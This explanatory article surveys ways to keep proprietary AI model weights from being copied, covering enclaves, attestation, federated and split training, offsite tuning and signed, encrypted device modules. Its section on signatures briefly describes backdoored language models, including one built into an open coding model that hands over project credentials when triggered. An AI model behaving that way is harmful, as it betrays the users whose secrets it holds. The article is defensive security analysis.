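# Keeping proprietary AI models from being copied: private training, signed device modules and secure enclaves

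## What is being protected, and from whom

The owner of an AI model often wants, with good reason, to let other people run, train or test it without letting them keep a copy. The techniques meant to make this possible come from cryptography, chip design and distributed machine learning, and they differ a good deal in what they prevent.

Google's Gemini illustrates the problem. In April 2025 Google announced that customers would be able to run Gemini in their own data centres, on NVIDIA servers they buy themselves, through a product named Google Distributed Cloud. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, explained that some organisations have to keep their data on their own premises and until then could choose only among open-source models. One version of the product is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. In July 2026 Google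 opened the product to Indian companies and public bodies, according to *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, described a further update in October that brought Gemini-based search to the air-gapped version.

A model that Google elsewhere sells by the query is installed on a machine the customer owns, in a building the customer controls. In the air-gapped version, Google cannot monitor it over a network. The customer's administrators can read the machine's disks and memory, as administrators ordinarily can.

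A customer that holds a copy of a model can leak it, as happened to the French company Mistral. In January 2024, a model named Miqu-1-70B appeared on the message board 4chan. It matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most of the first tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a watermarked copy of an older model, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a copy, could not have prevented the leak. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, count watermarks among the methods that detect theft only after it has happened.

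### Weights and architecture

Most of what is worth copying in an AI model is a list of numbers called weights. A 2024 report on securing weights by RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term for all the learnable parameters that a model derives from training. The architecture specifies how to use the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes it as the precise order and layout of the mathematical operations. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model.

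An owner may treat the weights and the implementation as separate secrets. *Talaria*, the system in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), keeps the weights on the provider's side but does not try to hide the whole implementation from the client. This is often sensible. Mistral's leaked model, for example, was based on Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, so only the weights were secret. Sometimes only a fraction of the weights is secret. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) protect a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that specialises a general model for one task, while the general model is public.

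Even a whole model is small enough to copy quickly. Stored at 16 bits each, 70 billion weights, the number in the leaked model's name, take up 140 GB. A link that carries 1 gigabit per second can transfer that in just under 19 minutes. Quantisation, which rounds each weight to fewer bits and loses some accuracy, can shrink the file further. At 4 bits per weight it is 35 GB and transfers in less than five minutes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. One trillion parameters at 16 bits take up 2 TB, which would take about four and a half hours to transfer on the same link.

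An owner who controls the network can slow the copying by capping outgoing traffic. At 1 megabit per second, the 140 GB would take 13 days to send, which gives someone a chance to notice. The owner can't impose that cap on a customer's premises, and an administrator can copy the model to a portable disk without using the network.

### Weight theft and imitation

Extraction means obtaining a usable copy of a model without permission, and there are two quite different ways to do it.

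In weight theft, an attacker copies the model's numerical parameters from a disk, from memory or from a network. The attacker then has an exact copy of the model and can run it or train it further without any limits the owner had placed on it.

An attacker can imitate a model without access to its file. The attacker asks the model questions, collects the answers and uses them to train a second model, the surrogate, until it behaves like the first. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are Anthropic's own figures. If they are right, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy legitimate user might well exceed. Some attackers instead try to calculate a model's weights from its answers.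 For practical purposes, this can be grouped with imitation because it also requires only the ability to ask the model questions.

A defence against theft of a model's weights may do nothing to prevent extraction through its outputs. Research papers acknowledge this in their threat models (the lists of attacks that the designs are meant to withstand). Li and colleagues run the whole computation inside an enclave, a region of a processor that the machine's own administrator cannot read, and they exclude extraction through legitimate outputs from their threat model. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design that divides the work between an enclave and an ordinary GPU, aims first to keep the user from inferring the weights. It treats this goal as readily achieved because the model runs on a remote server, and it excludes attacks that use crafted prompts to deduce the parameters. This division of labour is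 reasonable, but "protects the model" in the summary of such a paper nearly always means protection against weight theft. Conversely, limits on queries and checks on accounts do not hinder an administrator who copies the weights file.

### The three parties

Inference means running a model on an input to get an output. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to it. The model owner trained or adapted the model and wants to keep its weights and architecture secret from the other two. The data owner, usually the end user, wants to keep the inputs and outputs secret from the other two. The host supplies the machine and has no secrets of its own in the computation, but wants to be able to assure the others that it cannot see theirs.

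To multiply an input by a weight, a processor must have both in readable form, and the result is readable too. The secrets of two parties who don't trust each other, the owner of the input and the owner of the model, are therefore readable on the same machine, which belongs to a third party.

The host is also at risk, because the software that arrives with the model might be malicious and try to break into the rest of the machine (NVIDIA, *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*). Hiding the model's memory from the host makes such software harder to inspect while it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the program inside the enclave, and want the program to contain no secrets. It receives the weights and architecture afterwards, as encrypted data.

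One organisation often holds two of the roles. In *SpliTEE*, the company that serves the model also runs the servers, as with most chatbots, so an outsider who wants the weights has to break in or recruit an employee. When Gemini runs on a customer's premises, the customer is both data owner and host, and doesn't need to break in to get at the weights because it already has the machine. Li and colleagues consider a case with three separate parties, in which one company owns the adapter, another sends confidential requests, and a cloud operator runs the computer.

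All of this concerns the model while it is in use. The weights are also stored on the machines that trained them and in backups, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup may defeat the whole protection scheme.

### Attackers, ranked by access

How hard it is to extract a model depends mainly on how much of the machine the attacker can reach. The table assumes the owner has taken no special measures.

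| Attacker | What they can reach | Copying open to them |
|---|---|---|
| User with queries | The model's answers | Imitation |
| Device owner | A phone or other device with a model file on it | Imitation; theft of the weights on that device |
| Host administrator | The server's disks, memory, virtual machines and network | Imitation; theft of the full model's weights |
| Person with physical access to the server | All of that, and the memory modules, wiring and chips | Imitation; weight theft even where the hardware shuts out administrators |

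The ranking is rough. A device owner also has physical possession of the hardware, and ranks second only because a phone holds a much smaller model than a server does.

Host administrators deserve more attention than they usually get, because they need access to do their job. *CloakLM* (2026) explains why the weights are an easy target once loaded. Common serving software puts them in large unbroken blocks of the accelerator's memory (the accelerator is the chip, usually a GPU, that does most of the arithmetic), keeps them there for as long as the service runs, and reads them in a predictable order. This layout improves speed, but it also lets someone who can read the memory find the weights quickly.

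The sources disagree about whether hardware enclaves can withstand an attacker with physical access. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets, that they are tamper-proof against such an attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic instead list physical attacks among the risks that every such system inherits. One example is the cold boot attack, in which the attacker reads memory chips before their contents fade. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are the better guide here, and RAND's own report on model weights calls for protection against physical attack at the two highest of its five security levels. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose threat model Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, promises only to make reading an enclave uneconomic or impractical for whoever runs the machine. Whether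 an attack is uneconomic depends on what the model is worth to the attacker.

A customer that runs Gemini in its own building fits several rows of the table, because its staff can send queries, its administrators manage the servers, and its technicians can open the server cases.

### Encryption, signatures, enclaves and attestation

Encryption at rest protects a file on a disk, and encryption in transit protects it on a network; both are old and routine. Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that this protection ends when the model starts to process a prompt, which then sits in memory as readable text. The weights are also unencrypted in memory. Encryption in use closes part of this gap by having the processor encrypt whatever it writes to memory and decrypt it only for calculations. The calculations still use unencrypted numbers inside the chip. Some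 methods calculate directly on encrypted numbers, but Chrapek and colleagues put their overhead at up to 10,000 times.

A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The formula SHA-384 produces 384 bits whether the file is a single word or 140 GB of weights, and changing one weight changes the hash. To make a digital signature, the issuer of a file processes its hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who issued the file and that nobody has altered it. A signature does not hide the file's contents, so a signed model is as easy to copy as an unsigned one unless the owner also encrypts it.

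An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), combines encrypted memory with isolation: the hardware blocks everything outside the enclave, including the operating system, from accessing it, and disables debugging tools that could show what the program is doing. Software alone can't guarantee this protection, because an administrator can load other software that bypasses it. An enclave can hold a single program, as with Intel's SGX, or a whole virtual machine (a confidential virtual machine), as with Intel's TDX. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to work with, but it requires trusting the entire operating system inside the enclave.

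Attestation lets someone check remotely what is running in an enclave. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded there, and signs a statement that contains it. On Blackwell GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the signing key is fused into the silicon at the factory and is never exposed to software. A model owner can therefore withhold the key to the encrypted weights until the statement meets the owner's policy. Li and colleagues, for example, set their policy to accept the out-of-date security status reported by the cloud platform they used for their experiments. A valid attestation shows that the enclave is running the expected program, but that program may still have flaws.

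### Protecting the data and protecting the model

During inference, the prompt and the weights are in the same memory, so an enclave that keeps the host out of that memory protects both from it. This is why sellers tend to mention the two protections together. When NVIDIA announced the Gemini arrangement, it described "dual-layer protection" that keeps customers' prompts hidden and lets the model's owner guard against unauthorised access.

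Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the model's weights and protecting the user's data as independent goals, and a system may achieve either without the other. In one arrangement they describe, the user's request stays encrypted until it reaches the host, which decrypts it and passes it into the enclave. The enclave protects the weights from the host, but the host can read the user's data. The Canadian company Cohere focuses on protecting data in Model Vault, its service for business customers. Kerner reports that the service aims to keep customers' data from both the cloud provider and Cohere itself, which owns the model.

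Protecting data and protecting a model differ in who checks the attestation and who holds the key. To protect data, the user has to verify the enclave before sending a prompt, and again for each new connection. To protect a model, the owner has to verify the enclave before releasing a key that decrypts the same weights for every user. Li and colleagues do both on one machine. The client and the adapter's owner each connect separately, check the attestation, and release their own secret under their own rules.

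When Gemini runs on a customer's own premises, protecting the model's weights becomes more important relative to protecting the customer's data. Buck writes in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that the hardware hides prompts and fine-tuning data even from the infrastructure's operators. On the customer's premises, these operators usually work for the customer, who may still want to keep some of them away from classified files. They are also the people most able to take Google's weights.

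## Federated and split training: who ends up holding the model

A customer that runs Gemini in its own building holds the weights because the model has to be near the customer's data. The same problem arises in training. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to a model's owner can still help train the model, but then the model has to be sent to the hospital. Federated learning is the best-known way to do this. People often call it privacy-preserving, which is fair for the patient records, but the standard version gives every participant a copy of the model.

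### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard procedure, federated averaging. They had phones in mind. A central server keeps the current model. At the start of a round it picks some of the participants at random and sends each of them the model's weights. Each participant trains the model on its own data for one or more passes and sends back the weights it ends up with. The server then averages these, and participants with more data count for more:

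$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ denotes the weights that participant $k$ returns, $n_k$ the number of training examples it has, and $n$ the total across all $K$ participants.

Suppose three hospitals train a model that reads chest scans. The first has 6,000 scans, the second 3,000 and the third 1,000. One of the model's weights starts the round at 0.50. After training, the hospitals return 0.56, 0.44 and 0.70 for it. The server averages these values in proportion to each hospital's share of the scans, so the new weight is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.538. It does the same for every other weight and sends the results to the hospitals, and the next round begins.

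No scan has left its hospital, but all three hospitals now have every weight of the model on their own machines and get an improved version each round. The owner now has to guard four machines instead of one, and three of them belong to the hospitals. A hospital can copy the model by saving the file. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* that even a free rider can do this by joining the training, contributing nothing useful and downloading the latest model.

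The owner can't skip sending the weights, because the method relies on every participant starting the round with the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting points, the average was much worse than either model. When both models started from the same weights, the average was better than either. Sending out the model mattered little for phone keyboards, one of the original uses, since a model that suggests the next word usually has to be on the phone anyway.

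### What secure aggregation and differential privacy hide

The weights that a hospital sends back can still reveal something about its patients. For example, McMahan and colleagues point out that with some text models based on word counts, the update reveals exactly which words the user typed. Secure aggregation and differential privacy both reduce this risk, but they are easily mistaken for protection of the model.

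Secure aggregation keeps the server from seeing any one hospital's contribution. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) summarises a version by Bonawitz and others in which each pair of participants agrees on a secret key, from which both can derive the same random number. One adds the number to its contribution and the other subtracts it. The hospitals' contributions to the average in the example above are 0.336, 0.132 and 0.070. Say the first and second hospitals share the random number 5, the first and third share 2, and the second and third share 7. The first hospital sends 0.336 + 5 + 2 = 7.336, the second sends 0.132 − 5 + 7 = 2.132, and the third sends 0.070 − 2 − 7 = −8.930. Each of these reveals little to the server on its own, but they still add up to 0.538.

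Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record. Each hospital caps the size of its update and adds random noise to it, so that the update would look much the same with or without any one patient's scan. The noise reduces accuracy somewhat and can take time to generate. When Guo and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with four participants, the noise step took 10% of the running time.

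Both methods change what the hospitals send to the server, but the server still sends them the full model in readable form. With secure aggregation, every hospital receives the value 0.538, as before. With differential privacy, each receives a slightly noisier value, but the model is still usable. *PriFFT* (2025) therefore treats the exposure of trained parameters to participants as a separate threat and addresses it with secret sharing, a form of multi-party computation.

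### Why a small adapter does not protect the base model

Federated work on large language models is mostly fine-tuning, in which each institution adapts an existing model to its own material. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) explains why few people pre-train models this way. Pre-training text is mostly public, so institutions don't need to keep it in-house, and exchanging all the parameters would create too much traffic. Even when fine-tuning, institutions commonly reduce traffic by training only a low-rank adapter.

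The saving is large. Take one weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with about 7 billion parameters. It contains 16,777,216 numbers (16.8 million). An adapter of rank 8 leaves $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. For an input $x$, the layer then computes

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

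The thin matrices contain 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 trainable numbers, 256 times fewer than $W$. If each number takes 16 bits, a hospital sends 131 kB per round for $W$ instead of 33.6 MB.

The hospital needs more than the adapter, because the formula also contains $Wx$, which it can't compute without $W$. To find out how to change $A$ and $B$ in one layer, it also has to trace the error back from the model's final output through every later layer, so it needs the weights of those layers too. In the usual procedure, as *FISGuard* (2026) describes it, the server first distributes the whole pre-trained model, and later transfers contain only $A$ and $B$. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) states that methods of this kind need at least one copy of the entire model on the device.

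In the first round, the owner gives the clients a copy of the base model, which is a problem only if the model is proprietary. *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this problem among the field's open challenges.

### Split learning

In split learning, the owner cuts the model between layers and gives the participant only some of the pieces. With a language model, the participant typically gets the first few and last few layers, while the owner keeps the long middle section on its server. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) examines this set-up.

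To train on a batch of text, the hospital runs the first layers and sends the result, a large array of numbers called activations, to the owner. The owner runs the middle layers and sends back its own activations. The hospital runs the last layers, compares the output with the correct answer, and works out the gradients, which indicate how to change each of the model's weights to reduce the error. The gradients then go back along the same route. The middle layers stay with the owner, who never receives the text itself.

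*Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) tests split training on two models from Meta's open OPT family. The participant held 4 of the 24 layers of OPT-1.3B and 6 of the 32 layers of OPT-6.7B. Splitting need not reduce accuracy, because it moves the arithmetic to a different machine without changing it. After split training, OPT-1.3B's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose from 23.4% to 31.4%. Xiao and colleagues report the same score for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

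The main drawback is network traffic. The two sides exchanged 15.2 GB for OpenBookQA and 326 GB for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. OPT-1.3B takes up about 2.6 GB at 16 bits, so the PIQA run moved about 125 times the size of the model. The participant also needs the owner's server every time it uses the finished model.

A participant may be able to rebuild the layers it doesn't have. Li, Rakin and colleagues tested this on VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier with an accuracy of 91.9%. Their attacker knows the weights of its own layers and the architecture of the owner's. It receives gradients but never sees the model's predictions. If the owner keeps only one linear layer, $f(x) = W^{T}x$, a single gradient is enough, because the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the layer's weights. If the owner keeps more layers, the attacker has to train a surrogate for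 them instead. When the owner kept five layers, the attacker's copy reached over 90% accuracy. An attacker without any of the original training data still reached about 85%.

One of the most effective of the five attacks uses no gradients, so the owner can't prevent it by rationing them. The attacker keeps the genuine layers it holds, replaces those the owner holds with untrained ones, and trains the replacements on a small part of the original training data (1,000 pictures in one setting). The resulting copy is partly weight theft, since it combines some of the owner's original layers with ones the attacker has reconstructed.

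The attacks failed badly when the owner kept most of the layers. This is encouraging for language models, where the owner might keep 20 of 24 layers, but it is weak evidence because VGG-11 is tiny by comparison. Shi and colleagues measured their language models' exposure by counting the layers that the participant held, and did not try to rebuild the withheld layers.

The owner also can't protect itself by keeping more and more layers, because the fewer layers the participant runs, the more its activations resemble the raw data. Li, Rakin and colleagues consider such splits impractical for this reason. With the splits that Shi and colleagues used on OPT-1.3B, the server could reconstruct the training text from what it received. The reconstructions scored 86 to 94 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts overlap. The attack in *From Prompts to Responses* also recovers the model's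 answers. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) dismisses splitting a network as "security through obscurity", which seems right at least for the data.

As a partial defence, Shi and colleagues rounded most of the activations to 8 bits and trained the first layers to make their output less like their input. On OpenBookQA, this cut the reconstruction score during training from 89.4 to 37.7 and reduced traffic to 4.6 GB, but lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. At a score of 37.7, a good deal of the text still leaks, which a hospital might not accept.

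Sometimes the model's owner holds the outer layers and a partner supplies the server, so the outer layers' weights are the ones at risk. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) showed in *UnSplit* that a server that knows only the architecture of those layers can build a functionally similar copy of them without being detected.

### Offsite tuning

Offsite tuning avoids the constant traffic by giving the participant a stand-in for the withheld layers. In Xiao and colleagues' procedure, the owner uses a few complete layers at each end of the model as the adapter, which is much larger than a low-rank adapter, and compresses the middle section into a smaller version called an emulator. The participant receives both, trains the adapter on its own data, and returns it. The owner then attaches the trained adapter to the real middle section.

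The emulator has to be accurate enough to train the adapter properly, but too inaccurate to satisfy the participant. Xiao and colleagues formally require that, after training, the participant's small model perform worse than the owner's full model with the returned adapter. Their results meet this condition to very different degrees. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two OPT language models and for EVA, an image model.

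| Model and test | Participant's small model, trained | Owner's model with returned adapter | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, ARC-Easy (science questions) | 45.0 | 66.8 | Not measured |
| OPT-1.3B, OpenBookQA (science questions) | 24.8 | 29.0 | 31.4 |
| OPT-1.3B, WebQuestions (factual questions) | 24.3 | 26.2 | 31.2 |
| OPT-1.3B, SciQ (science questions) | 92.2 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
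| EVA, CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

On SciQ and CIFAR-10, the participant could keep the small model and hardly notice the difference. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the image tests are too easy to show how large and small models differ, and expect a wider gap on harder tasks. That may well be true, but many business tasks are also easy enough that a small model would do about as well as a large one.

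The wide performance gap on OPT-6.7B doesn't show that the full model is safe from copying. The researchers made that emulator by dropping 10 of the 28 middle layers and leaving the others unchanged. The participant also received the 4 adapter layers, and so held 22 of the model's 32 layers exactly as Meta had trained them. The small model performs badly because of the missing layers, and someone with enough data and computing power might train replacements, much as the attackers of VGG-11 did. Nobody has shown that this works on a language model of this size. Xiao and colleagues leave the reconstruction of the full model to future research, as do Shi and colleagues, who tested offsite tuning two years later.

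Offsite tuning requires little computation and network traffic from the participant. Combined with a low-rank adapter, it raised the training speed of OPT-1.3B from 1,316 to 8,525 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while the adapter alone reached 3,379. Shi and colleagues measured 3.5 GB of traffic with OPT-1.3B, against 15.2 GB for split learning on OpenBookQA. To use the finished model, however, the participant has to send its text to the owner in readable form, unless it keeps the trained adapter and sends only activations, as Shi and colleagues propose.

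With several participants, the accuracy losses can be much worse. *FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a federated version of offsite tuning on LLaMA2-7B, with four participants and an emulator half the size of the model. Average accuracy over eight tests rose from 0.50 for the untuned model to 0.53, compared with 0.77 for central training, which uses all the data in one place. On Mistral-7B, the same federated method gained about one percentage point, while central training gained almost 14.

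Their alternative gives the participants more to work with. The owner measures how much each layer changes the data passing through it and sends out the half of the layers that change it most. The participants train this half model, the proxy, with low-rank adapters. The owner merges their results over several rounds, then replaces the corresponding layers of its own model with the trained ones. This raised the average on LLaMA2-7B to 0.70, but the participants sent about four times as many numbers per round as in federated offsite tuning.

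Once trained, the proxy averages 0.64 on its own, against 0.50 for the owner's full untuned model. On the four language-understanding tests, it also beats the owner's finished model, 0.86 to 0.80. A participant that needed a model for tasks like these would have little reason to come back to the owner. Fan and colleagues argue that the proxy is weak on its own, but that is true only before training, when it averages 0.37. They accurately say that they aim to reduce direct exposure and offer no formal guarantee. Because they simulated closed models with openly available ones, their results don't show how an owner of a closed model would judge the risk.

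### Training inside confidential virtual machines

An owner can also send the participant the entire model, but run it in a confidential virtual machine. FLARE is NVIDIA's federated learning software, and the company's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes a mode that protects the model's code and weights at the participants' sites.

In this mode the hospital starts a prepared virtual machine with an encrypted disk on its own server. The model's owner releases the model only after the machine has passed attestation. The hospital supplies the data, but its administrators can't log in to the virtual machine, because FLARE disables interactive login, blocks remote access by SSH, and closes all network ports except those the training needs. The GPU is part of the protected environment, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between it and the processor. Training can follow ordinary federated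 averaging, so the full weights are still on the hospital's server, but the hospital can't read them.

The hospital also gives up the ability to watch what the program does with its records. It has to rely on the parties to approve the training code in advance, and on attestation to show that the approved code is running.

NVIDIA offers the mode as a technical preview, and organisations must request the scripts that build the virtual machines. The mode requires an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, and an H100 or Blackwell GPU. Support for Intel's TDX is still to come.

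NVIDIA also acknowledges several remaining risks. Someone who alters the training code before the virtual machine starts could add a few lines that copy out the keys or the weights. Attestation won't detect this unless the measurement covers the application as well as the system beneath it. A flaw in the training program can leak the model from inside the virtual machine. Checkpoints, the copies of the model saved at intervals during training, may be readable if the program writes them to the host's disk. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing or power use, also remain possible.

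FLARE has another confidential option, which runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and lets each participant check the central server before sending it an update. NVIDIA recommends it to organisations that care mainly about their data and are willing to share training code and model architectures with one another, so it does not suit an owner who wants to keep the model from the participants.

The slowdown seems modest. Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, trained two small image classifiers with one server and three participants, the same arrangement as in the hospital example. With Intel's TDX and encrypted connections, 100 rounds of training took 86 minutes instead of 70 for one model and dataset. In the worst case, they took 78 minutes instead of 53, about 1.5 times as long. Intel's older SGX roughly doubled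 the time. These tests used ordinary processors without GPUs, and the larger model was only 43 MB.

Guo and colleagues report that running FLARE in confidential virtual machines on H100 GPUs slowed the training of GPT-2 by about 4% and that of the smaller DistilGPT2 by about 1%. The overhead could differ for the 7-billion-parameter models in the offsite-tuning experiments, which are more than 50 times larger than GPT-2, with its 124 million parameters.

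Guo and colleagues' own system, VerifiableFL, runs on top of FLARE, but its purpose is to let an auditor check how the participants trained a model. Each training step, such as a hospital's local training, the addition of noise or the averaging, runs in its own isolated environment. The hardware then signs a record containing hashes of the step's input, code and output. The auditor links the records by matching the output of one step to the input of the next. If a hospital skips the noise or changes its dataset halfway through, the hashes no longer match or a record is missing. For 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, checking the signatures and linking the records took 19 seconds.

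VerifiableFL made training 6% slower than unprotected training for DistilGPT2, just under 10% slower for GPT-2, and 11% slower for LeNet, a very small image classifier whose short training time makes fixed overhead more noticeable. The full design needs changes to AMD's firmware, which the researchers could not make, so they measured a version with slightly weaker security on existing hardware.

Guo and colleagues call their isolated environments exclaves. An exclave stops the participant from tampering with the training, but not from reading the weights. Attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, so the researchers deliberately avoided making the auditor's evidence depend on an enclave's ability to keep them. The owner of a proprietary model can't make the same choice, because the enclave has to keep the weights secret.

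## Signed and encrypted model modules on devices

After training, the owner may want the model to run on machines that other people own. Suppose the chest-scan model goes into portable X-ray machines, which clinics buy and use in places without a network connection. Every machine has to store the weights, and a clinic can open the case and read them.

Owners usually respond by shipping the model as a signed and encrypted module. In this example the module has four files: 800 MB of weights, a configuration file that describes the architecture, a program that prepares each scan for the model, and a list of the diagnoses that the model's outputs represent. Signing and encryption serve different purposes, but people often assume that signing provides the protection that actually comes from encryption.

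### Building and signing the module

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. On the build machine, the owner computes a hash of each file, writes the hashes into a list called the manifest, and signs the manifest, so one signature covers all four files.

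Signing each file separately would be simpler but weaker. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could mix signed files that were never meant to go together. The X-ray machine might combine new weights with an old list of diagnoses, both signed, and report pneumonia as a healthy lung. Signing the whole module as one block prevents this, but the owner has to process all 800 MB again after changing one line of the configuration. With a manifest, a computer can hash the files in parallel, and a recipient can check only the files it needs.

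The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files don't change. The separate file has three layers: the manifest, an envelope around it that adds the signature, and an outer layer that adds the public key or certificate a recipient needs to check the signature. Red Hat demonstrates the format on Granite, a small language model from IBM. The signed model passes verification, but fails after someone deletes its configuration file, even though the weights haven't changed.

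The owner must also protect the signing key, because anyone who steals it can issue malicious models in the owner's name. The open-source project Sigstore reduces this risk by avoiding a permanent key. In the procedure that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, the training system proves its identity through a login service and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. It then records the signature and certificate in a log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. A recipient checks that the signature is valid, comes from an identity they trust and appears in the log, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

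Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch the log for unexpected entries under their own name, which could expose an employee who is signing models without permission. An owner that does not want to publish its signing activity can run a private copy of the system or sign with an ordinary key.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has put an OpenSSF signature on every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, but it signs them just before publication, so the signature would also cover any changes an insider had made by then. The Coalition considers a signature at publication a worthwhile addition to one from training.

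### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves only who issued the model files and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't prove that the model is accurate, fair or robust, as the Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges, and it doesn't make the weights any harder to read.

The Coalition lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, which could mislead an owner worried about theft. It argues that if a company signs all its models, nobody can release another model and pass it off as that company's. This protects the company's name, but a thief who only wants to use the weights can delete the signature file.

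Signing mainly benefits the recipient. This is clearest with open-weight models, where there is nothing to hide because developers publish the weights. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA issued joint guidance for businesses that run such models, announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise businesses to check a model's signature before testing its behaviour, and to record its integrity as an open risk if it has no signature.

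The order makes sense because tests can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery built one into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the altered model ran in a coding tool and met its trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Any change alters the hash, so the altered file can't pass as the developer's signed original. But the attacker can still sign it under another name, so the recipient has to decide whose signatures to accept.

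The X-ray machines need the same protection. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2021 attack called DeepPayload, which inserted backdoors into models that app developers had already compiled and shipped, and worked on 54 of 116 Android apps. A 2023 attack changed only the code that prepares images for the model, and succeeded in about 82% of 320 apps. The manifest should therefore cover the image-preparation code as well as the weights.

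### Encrypting the weights for particular machines

The owner encrypts the weights with a random key, called the content key, to keep them secret on the way to the clinics. The owner can then send the encrypted module over any network or on a memory stick. The content key needs more protection, because a clinic that obtained it in readable form could decrypt the weights or pass the key on.

A device-bound key lets the owner deliver the content key securely. Each X-ray machine contains a security chip with its own private key, which never leaves the chip. The owner encrypts the content key with the matching public key, which isn't secret, and only the chip in that machine can decrypt it. If a clinic copies the whole storage drive to a second machine, the second machine's chip can't recover the content key.

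The owner needs to encrypt the weights only once, however many machines there are. With 2,048-bit RSA, a common encryption method, the encrypted content key is 256 bytes. For 5,000 machines, the owner produces one 800 MB file and 5,000 encrypted copies of the key, which total 1.28 MB.

Before sending the content key, the owner has to know that the public key belongs to a security chip. Otherwise, a clinic could generate a key pair on a laptop and ask for the content key encrypted under the laptop's public key. Chip makers therefore sign the public keys of genuine chips, and the owner checks that signature. Similar schemes exist for servers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on one whose public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

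An encrypted module still needs a signature. Every machine uses the same content key, so anyone who extracted it from one could encrypt altered weights that the others would decrypt without error. The machines could detect the change only by checking the hash against the signed manifest.

The manifest lists the hash of the plain weights, which a machine can compute only after decrypting them. The Coalition recommends checking a model right after the download and again just before loading it into memory. An owner can make both checks possible by signing a second manifest that lists the encrypted files.

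### From secure boot to a loaded model

A signature gives no protection if a clinic can replace the program that checks it with one that accepts every module. Secure boot prevents this by starting the device from a small program in permanent memory, which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory.

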